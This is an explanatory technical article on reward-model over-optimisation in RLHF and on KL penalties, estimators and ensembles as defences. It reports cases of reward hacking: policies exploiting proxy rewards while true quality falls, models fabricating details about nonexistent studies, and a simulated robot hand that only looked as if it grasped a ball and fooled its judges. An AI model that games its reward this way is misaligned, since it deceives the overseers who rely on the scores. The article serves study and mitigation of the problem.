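# Reward-model ensembles, KL penalties, early stopping and small adapters as defences against over-optimising a learned reward

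## What over-optimisation is and how it is measured

Reward-model over-optimisation can occur when developers train a language or image model to score well on a learned measure of human preference. Training improves the model's output at first, but past some point the output gets worse while the score keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. In machine learning, the problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used since the early 2020s to turn text predictors into assistants. The usual defences either make the score harder to exploit or limit how far the training can go.

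Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and people cannot read every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore collect human judgements on a sample of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Its score is the *proxy reward*. The model they then train against this score is the *policy*, which is a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

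Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observed over-optimisation with human judges. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, optimised them to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and under the strongest, its predictions were anti-correlated with their preferences.

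### From comparisons to a score

The raw material of a reward model is a set of comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one; Stiennon and colleagues released almost 65,000 such judgements. To build the reward model they took a language model that they had already fine-tuned on summaries and added an output layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links these numbers to choices:

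P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log P over the choices the labellers made, so a confident wrong prediction adds much more to the loss than an uncertain one. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities the same. This is why experimenters shift the scores to a common zero before they compare reward models.

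A learned reward model predicts human preferences fairly well but has particular blind spots. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved existing summaries. When the edits also shortened the summary, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model overvalued length, and the policies learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the policies' advantage over the human-written summaries by about five percentage points but did not eliminate it.

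### Two ways to optimise against it

The simpler method is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any weights. It takes a lot of compute to run but works surprisingly well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model with web access, the best of 64 responses outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because 64 attempts visited many more web pages.

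Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most experiments on this subject, changes the policy itself. The policy writes a batch of responses, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores each finished response. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO then makes the tokens of responses that score above this estimate more probable and the tokens of responses that score below it less probable, while limiting how far each update moves the policy. The updated policy writes a new batch and the cycle repeats. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted from the reward a penalty for the policy's distance from the model they started with. A coefficient β scales this KL penalty.

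### Measuring distance in nats

To draw the rise and fall as a curve, one needs a horizontal axis that records how much optimisation has taken place. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and a fixed reference model π_ref, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

KL = average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses y that the policy writes

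The KL divergence is calculated with the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and after training the policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always answers "yes", the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum when the reference model has two equally likely answers. Many formulas are simpler when written in terms of d, the square root of the divergence.

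For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be estimated from n alone, without access to the model's probabilities. Keeping the best of n draws is roughly like sampling only from the top 1/n of the distribution, which gives a divergence of log n nats. A more careful calculation gives a slightly smaller value, log n − (n−1)/n. Researchers treated this formula as the true divergence for years, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

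| n | log n − (n−1)/n | True divergence, two equally likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 |

The formula fails when the same response recurs among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For an answer several paragraphs long, δ is usually tiny and the formula is close to exact. For a one-word answer, δ can be large and the formula can be inaccurate. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the divergence of its best-of-n policies as "at most" the formula's value.

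### The experiment of 2022

Human judgement is too slow and costly to trace a whole curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that people cannot provide timely numerical scores during a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold reward, which the optimisation did not use. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is much larger than the proxies to imitate the gap between human preferences and a learned reward, since those preferences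 are presumably too complex for a network of finite size to capture.

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 synthetic comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. The policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and they also used a 6-billion-parameter size for comparison. They left out the KL penalty in all but one set of runs because they had found that it widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards.

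With the coefficients renamed a and b, the curves that fitted the gold reward were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here R is the gain over the starting policy, a sets how steeply the gold reward rises, and b sets how strongly it bends back down. The values of a and b differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. The curve held when they later extended best-of-n to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, so it predicted results that had not been used to choose it. The evidence for the reinforcement learning curve is weaker. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the origin, and the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, although it seemed eventually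 to grow roughly in proportion to d.

The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative of ad − bd² is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

The following examples use invented coefficients to show the scale. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 1 at d = 2, which is 4 nats and corresponds to about n = 148. The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, reinforcement learning peaks at d = e, about 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. For any coefficients, doubling d from its peak value removes the entire gain under best-of-n but leaves about 61% of it under reinforcement learning, and the location of the reinforcement learning peak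 is very sensitive to b because b appears in an exponent. In this example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20.

These curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold reward changes less smoothly as the number of samples grows. Gao and colleagues print the responses that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with nearly four times the proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55.

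### What moves the curve

With a larger reward model, the true reward peaks further from the initial policy. As Gao and colleagues increased the proxy's size, *b* fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, they could keep *a* constant across all sizes and vary only *b*. They attribute *b* mainly to the policy's responses drifting out of the range on which the proxy was trained. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length long after it stops helping. They link *a* to a different loss, which comes from selecting responses for the random part of their score.

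More comparisons also help. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size scored barely better than chance. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold reward, but one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, however they had reached that loss, but called their evidence weak.

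This has not held as a general rule. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained reward models that compare two stories and write a verdict, some after reasoning and some directly. The reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained against the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy under the reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 (calculated from pairwise wins, as in chess) and fell to 501 by the end of the run, while the policy under the direct judge peaked at 961. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, accuracy on a fixed test set is evidently a poor guide to how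 a reward model behaves once a policy is training against it.

Policy size seemed to have little effect on over-optimisation in the 2022 experiment. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is only weak evidence because the experiment tested just two sizes.

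### Why nats do not compare across methods

Gao and colleagues warn against judging whether best-of-n or PPO is more dangerous by which one peaks at fewer nats. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows with log n. PPO builds each update on the last one, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO therefore uses far more nats for the same gain, and it also needs more of them to do the same damage. Nats also differ in how much they affect behaviour, which OpenAI summarises as "not all nats are equal". A policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, such as using one synonym more often than another, and every such change adds to the divergence. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats.

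The two methods look much more alike when the proxy reward is on the horizontal axis. PPO starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and then reaches a higher peak. Divergence is still a good measure for a single method in a fixed set-up. Researchers also watch it during training because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

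### What the work of 2026 adds

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for the height of the peak. Their argument treats choosing a response as picking from a set of random draws whose gold rewards follow a bell curve. With M comparisons to learn from, no policy can gain more than

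√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

standard deviations of gold reward, where p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. While the divergence is the smaller term, the bound equals √2 × d, a straight line in d, which matches the rising part of the 2022 curves. Once the data term is the smaller one, further divergence buys nothing. If pM were 10,000, the bound would stop rising at about 9.9 nats. Hence their advice to let the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

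The bound levels off where the measured curves turn down, so the theory explains the rise and plateau in gold reward but not the fall. Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly attainable using a construction in which the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. With such a proxy, the average gold reward does not fall. It falls in practice because real proxies are worse estimates.

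Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. The peak gold reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M and 0.571 for M. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, log M fit the smallest proxy marginally better. The finding that peak reward grows very slowly with data therefore looks secure, but the square root less so. If the square root is right, a developer must square the number of comparisons to raise the √(log M) term by 41%. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies with reinforcement learning, so they did not re-examine the 2022 curve for PPO in a comparable way.

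Not every long run ends in a visible decline. Wang and colleagues trained policies of about 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with a light KL penalty (β = 0.005) and found that the gold reward flattened, never falling more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this to the penalty. To measure over-optimisation in such cases, they use one minus the ratio of the gain in gold reward to the gain in proxy reward, which does not depend on a fall. The result is 0 if the whole proxy gain is real, 1 if none of it is, and above 1 if quality drops. By the end of training it was between 0.41 and 0.66. In one run it had been 0.07 after 50 steps, so most of the early proxy gain was real, but very little of what came later was.

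### What a gold reward leaves out

All of these curves show how far a proxy departs from another model, the gold model. The evidence on whether the gold model itself tracks human judgement is mostly indirect. The 32-billion-parameter gold model of Raychev and colleagues matched 79% of the labels in a held-out set of stories, but those labels came from Reddit votes because nobody had compared the stories in pairs. They note that this figure concerns stories written by people. It does not establish that the gold model accurately scores the text a policy writes after long optimisation, which matters most for studying over-optimisation.

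This design cannot detect errors that the proxy and gold rewards share. Wang and colleagues went further than most to guard against this. They averaged two gold models from different families, whose scores correlated at 0.925, and checked the result with judges from a third family, which agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs. Even so, when they asked their policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, those trained against one of the proxies invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. The average gold reward over ordinary prompts, which rarely included such questions, had looked flat and missed this increase.

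Gao and colleagues identify another gap that no gold model can reveal, between what labellers choose and what they want. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it were grasping a ball, and the people judging it approved. A gold model trained on such approvals would repeat their mistake and give the behaviour a high score.

The rise and fall itself does not depend on this setup, since Stiennon and colleagues saw it with human judges. But the exact position of the peak depends on the gold model, the proxy and the optimiser, so a figure such as "10 nats" should not be used as a safety limit for a new system.

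### Where the four defences act

An ensemble changes the reward. Several reward models score each response, and a formula combines their scores so that an error in one of them counts for less. A KL penalty changes the objective by subtracting from the reward β times the policy's divergence from the reference model, which discourages the policy from moving far from that model. Early stopping shortens the training. It is simple, but the developer normally sees only the proxy reward, which doesn't show when the true reward has peaked. The last defence limits the change to the weights, either by training a small adapter on top of a frozen model or by scaling the learned change down when the model is in use.

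An ensemble is an attempt to lower b in the 2022 curves, while early stopping picks a point on the existing curve. Experiments are needed to tell whether a KL penalty or a small adapter does more than pick a point.

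## How a KL penalty holds a policy near its reference model

A KL penalty puts a price on distance. The policy can still move away from the reference model, but a move pays only if it adds more proxy reward than β times the divergence it adds. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = average of r(y) over the policy's responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the proxy reward of response y. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this objective to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human judgements. They wanted the penalty to keep the responses varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only the style.

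The coefficient β is measured in points of reward per nat, so its value is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses, which makes values of β easier to compare across reward models.

### The best policy under the penalty

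The objective has an exact solution. Written as a sum over responses, it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution,

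π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states, so the result also holds beyond single replies.

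The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β concentrates probability on the responses with the highest scores. Any response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the best policy, whatever its score.

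With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the formula becomes very simple. If the reference model passes with probability q, the best policy passes with probability

p = e^(1/β) q / (1 − q + e^(1/β) q)

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n for image generators, uses this form to predict the effect of training from the untrained model's pass rate. Under the penalty, the odds of passing can grow by at most a factor of e^(1/β). A model that starts at a 10% pass rate can therefore reach at most 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1.

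### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is useless but harmless, B is good, and C is a rare bad answer that the reward model greatly overrates.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.699 | 0.300 | 0.001 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −2 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(4) = 54.6. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.699, 0.815 and 0.055, which add up to 1.569. Dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities in the β = 1 row below. The other rows are calculated the same way.

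| | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.699 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.582 | 0.412 | 0.006 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 0.445 | 0.520 | 0.035 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.376 | 0.506 | 2.40 | −0.64 | 3.02 |

As β falls to 1, the policy mostly shifts probability from A to B, and the true reward improves. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares every multiplier, which raises B's from 2.7 to 7.4 but C's from 55 to 2,981. C then becomes the most likely answer, although its probability under the reference model is only one in a thousand. The true reward peaks at a β just above 1, while the proxy reward keeps rising as β falls.

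C scores three points more than B but starts out 300 times rarer, so it becomes more likely than B once exp(3/β) exceeds 300, which happens when β falls below 3/log 300, or about 0.53. The extra reward needed to offset rarity grows only with the logarithm of that rarity, so an answer ten times rarer than C would need just 2.3β more points to end up as likely as C. At β = 0.05, one extra point of proxy reward can make up for an answer starting out about 485 million times rarer. Whether the penalty protects against bad answers therefore depends heavily on the size of the reward model's rarest errors.

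### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result to give an updated belief. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) take the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Training with the penalty then amounts to approximating the updated distribution as closely as the network can. A large β means weak evidence and a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes. As β shrinks, the reward model's score comes to count as nearly certain evidence.

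On this view, the penalty would be needed even if the reward were perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and connect it with the repetitive, less fluent text that earlier researchers got by maximising reward alone in translation, summarisation and dialogue. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the task, since the method's success seems to come from the penalty rather than from maximising reward. That conclusion is partly a matter of taste, because the two descriptions lead to the same optimum.

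More usefully, Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can fail. It can aim at the wrong distribution, or it can fail to reach the one it aims at. In the example, the policy at β = 0.5 has reached its target exactly, but the target is bad because the evidence for C is false. A better optimiser would only get there sooner. They acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why the average reward in one set of experiments rose almost linearly with the square root of the divergence.

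Real training often stops well short of π*, partly because a policy can learn only from responses it produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one film quotation and gave nothing for near misses. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after some 40 steps without progress. Another, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. A policy could similarly take a long time to find an answer like C, at 0.1%, and the true reward would look healthy until it did. Clay and colleagues also found that a reward with partial credit can teach a model responses it almost never gave before, so the rarity of a bad response doesn't reliably prevent the policy from learning it.

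### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible response, so developers estimate it from the responses the policy writes. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-ratio is therefore a sum over tokens. Each token contributes

β × [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)]

to the penalty. A token with a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference model costs 0.69β. A token that the policy has made less likely earns a small bonus instead. In the usual arrangement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the penalty falls on each token as the policy writes it, and the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response.

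This plain log-ratio, known as k1, has the right average but fluctuates a lot and can be negative, although a true divergence cannot. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained two alternatives. With u standing for π_ref(token)/π(token), the three estimators are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k2 and k3 are never negative. The average of k2 differs slightly from the true KL, while the average of k3 equals it, because the added term u − 1 averages zero over the policy's own samples. The table below applies all three estimators to a reference model that outputs "yes" 50% of the time and two policies, one that outputs "yes" 60% of the time and one that does so 90% of the time.

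| | 60% "yes": average | 60% "yes": standard deviation | 90% "yes": average | 90% "yes": standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True KL | 0.0201 | – | 0.368 | – |
| k1 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| k2 | 0.0199 | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| k3 | 0.0201 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

Near the reference model, k3 is far steadier than k1. This advantage disappears further away because u becomes very large for tokens whose probability the policy has reduced to almost zero. An estimator can also sum over every possible next token, using the probabilities the policy computes, instead of using only the token drawn. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists this full sum as exact for a single position. For whole responses, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which replaces part of the random sampling with an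 exact average.

### In the reward or in the loss

Developers can subtract the penalty from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, subtracted k1 from the reward. The algorithms RLOO and REINFORCE++ do the same, according to *SeRL* (2025). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, compares responses to the same prompt instead of using PPO's value function. It normally adds k3 to the loss.

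Whether the KL estimate goes in the reward or the loss matters because training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number that raises or lowers a response's reward. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimate but doesn't account for how changing the policy also changes which responses it writes. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derived the gradients and trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

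| Estimator and place | Gradient of the KL for whole responses | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Putting k1 in the loss applies effectively no penalty. The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so k1's gradient averages zero and only adds noise. Putting k3 in the loss, as GRPO does, pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but the average gradient is that of the forward KL divergence at each token, which averages over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's. The closed-form optimum π* therefore describes such runs only loosely.

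Using k1 in the reward gave better results than the other stable setting, k3 in the loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 6% on maths tests and 19% on science questions outside the training material. The 8-billion-parameter model gained mainly in maths. The researchers rewarded answers that a program could check, so the experiment provides evidence about training stability but little about how policies exploit a learned reward model.

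The k2 estimator has the wrong average, but its gradient is correct when it is used in the loss. k2 is half the square of the log-ratio, so its gradient is the log-ratio times the gradient of log π, which is the same as what k1 produces in the reward. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopts k2 partly for this reason. k2 also avoids the exponential in k3, which can become very large when the log-ratio covers a whole response.

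DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, corrected k3 instead. The report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes noisy updates when the current policy gives a sampled token a much lower probability than the reference model does. DeepSeek multiplied k3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older copy that generated the response. This restores the part of the gradient that is missing when k3 is used in the loss. DeepSeek calls the result unbiased, which is true for the divergence at each token. The correction is incomplete for the divergence of whole responses, which Shah and colleagues consider.

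### Letting β follow a target

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β adjust itself:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 8.8, then e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats, e would be 0.5, but the limit cuts it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. β can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. This slow response prevents sudden jumps in β, but it also means a fast-moving policy can overshoot the target.

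*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) records a run in which the controller started at β = 0.05 and the reward began to fall halfway through. The policy had moved so far that the penalty dominated the reward. Developers who use the controller also still face the hardest decision, because they must pick a safe divergence instead of a safe β. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.2 nats would have worked well and one of 3 nats would have been disastrous.

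PyTorch still offers the method as *AdaptiveKLController*, but Lambert reports that TRL, a widely used training library, removed its version in a rewrite. Most developers who keep the penalty now use a small constant β.

### Which model to stay near

The reference model is usually the starting policy, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that it can be an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. Using the starting policy makes sense when the reward model was trained on comparisons of its responses, because the proxy reward is then most reliable for similar responses. But in a long training run, a fixed reference can keep the policy from making real improvements.

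The reference model's weights can instead be a moving average of the policy's recent weights. After each update, the developer might keep 99% of the old average and mix in 1% of the new policy's weights. The penalty then resists sudden changes but lets the policy drift slowly without a fixed limit. Researchers proposed such references for preference training in 2024, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) combines one with a different way of computing the divergence.

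Another option is to periodically replace the reference with the current policy. If the first round reaches its optimum, the formula for π* gives a new reference proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, which gives π_ref exp(2r/β), the optimum for half the original β. After k rounds, the policy has the optimum for β/k. Two rounds at β = 1 would take the three-answer example from a true reward of 0.45 to −0.64, even though the penalty looks moderate in both rounds.

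Resets can do better than this calculation suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares them with a fixed β and with a schedule that lowers β to β/i in round i, which gives the schedule and the resets the same optimum in every round. The schedule beat the fixed β, and the resets beat the schedule. The researchers attribute this to each reset tying the policy to a good region found in the previous round, while the schedule still measures distance from the original model. Longer rounds also gave more gold reward for the same divergence. Because the optima are identical, the resets' advantage over the schedule must come from the path training takes, so it may not carry over to runs trained to convergence.

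### PPO's separate limit on each update

PPO has its own limit on policy changes, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. It compares the new policy with the copy that generated the current batch of responses. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, PPO removes the incentive to push it further in that direction. For the next batch, PPO uses the updated policy as the new baseline.

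These small steps add up. If each batch raised the probability of answer C by the full 20%, C would go from 0.001 to about one half in 34 batches without any single update exceeding the limit. Only the KL penalty measures the total distance from the reference model. GRPO's formula contains both the limit and the penalty, with one ratio to the older copy and one to the reference model.

A KL penalty can also limit how much the policy changes in each update. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small policies from scratch, so there was no pretrained model to stay near. It set β to 0.04 and measured the divergence from the policy that had just written the responses. Without this term, GRPO's error grew during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty stabilised the updates but did not limit how far the policy could eventually move.

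### How developers set β in 2025 and 2026

Published values of β are small and differ widely. Lambert gives 0.05 for open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, with the penalty in the loss. *Target Policy Optimization* uses 0.001 for language models solving school maths problems. Shah and colleagues used 0.005 in runs where the responses came from outdated copies of the policy, and the penalty stabilised some of these runs that broke down without it. In their other maths runs, lower values of β gave better scores. These numbers are hard to compare because the reward scale, the estimator and the placement of the penalty all vary.

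Many recipes that use automatically checkable rewards, such as those based on maths answers or program tests, leave out the KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that reason with tools, lists a KL coefficient of 0.0. Lambert reports that Zhipu removed the penalty for GLM-5 "to accelerate RL improvement" and that the recipes for Moonshot's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no reference model. DeepSeek sets the penalty's strength separately for each domain and found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

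Part of the reasoning is that a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less to protect against. The other part is that training now breaks down for a different reason. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Lambert, a co-author, says that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they set β = 0 in the final recipe. Training was stable when tasks took fewer than five turns and became more unstable when they took more than ten. He attributes the instability to mismatches between the policy under training and the copy that generates the responses, which a penalty on distance from the original model does not address. The recipe instead ignores tokens whose probabilities under the two copies differ too much.

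Setting β to zero has a drawback that a better checker cannot remove. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then contains no reference to the base model, so nothing in it discourages the policy from forgetting what it knew. Automatic checks are also not always sound. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit their generated tasks, it judged 76.4% of the checkers too weak to enforce a correct solution and found that 10.9% of the tasks gave away the answer at the start. They repaired the faulty tasks before training. Without such an audit, training with β = 0 would have rewarded many wrong solutions, with no penalty to slow the policy's move towards them.

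## Experiments on whether KL penalties prevent over-optimisation

There is good evidence that a KL penalty can delay the decline in gold reward, so that a run of a given length ends with better output. The evidence is mixed on whether it also raises the best gold reward that training reaches at any point. There is very little evidence that it removes the exploit, so that the policy no longer gains from bad responses that the reward model overrates.

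### The test of 2022

Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a proxy reward model of the same size and varied the strength of the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the KL divergence kept growing during training. With a strong penalty, both the divergence and the gold reward levelled off. But when they plotted gold reward against divergence, all the runs fell on the same curve. The penalty changed where a policy settled on that curve but did not shift the reward-KL frontier, so its effect on the gold reward was like that of early stopping.

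For example, the gold reward on the invented reinforcement learning curve from the first section (a = 1, b = 0.5) peaks at 1.36, at 7.4 nats. A penalty that holds the policy at 3 nats would leave the gold reward at 1.26, and one that lets it drift to 20 nats would leave it at 1.12. No β can raise the gold reward above 1.36, and the policy gets the full gain only if β happens to hold it near 7.4 nats.

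At the same KL divergence, penalised policies scored higher on the proxy reward than unpenalised ones. The objective should produce this result, because policies with the same divergence receive the same penalty, so the optimal policy must have at least as much proxy reward as any other policy at its divergence. An unpenalised run can diverge partly through changes that don't raise the proxy reward. Surprisingly, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the penalty only widened the gap between the two scores.

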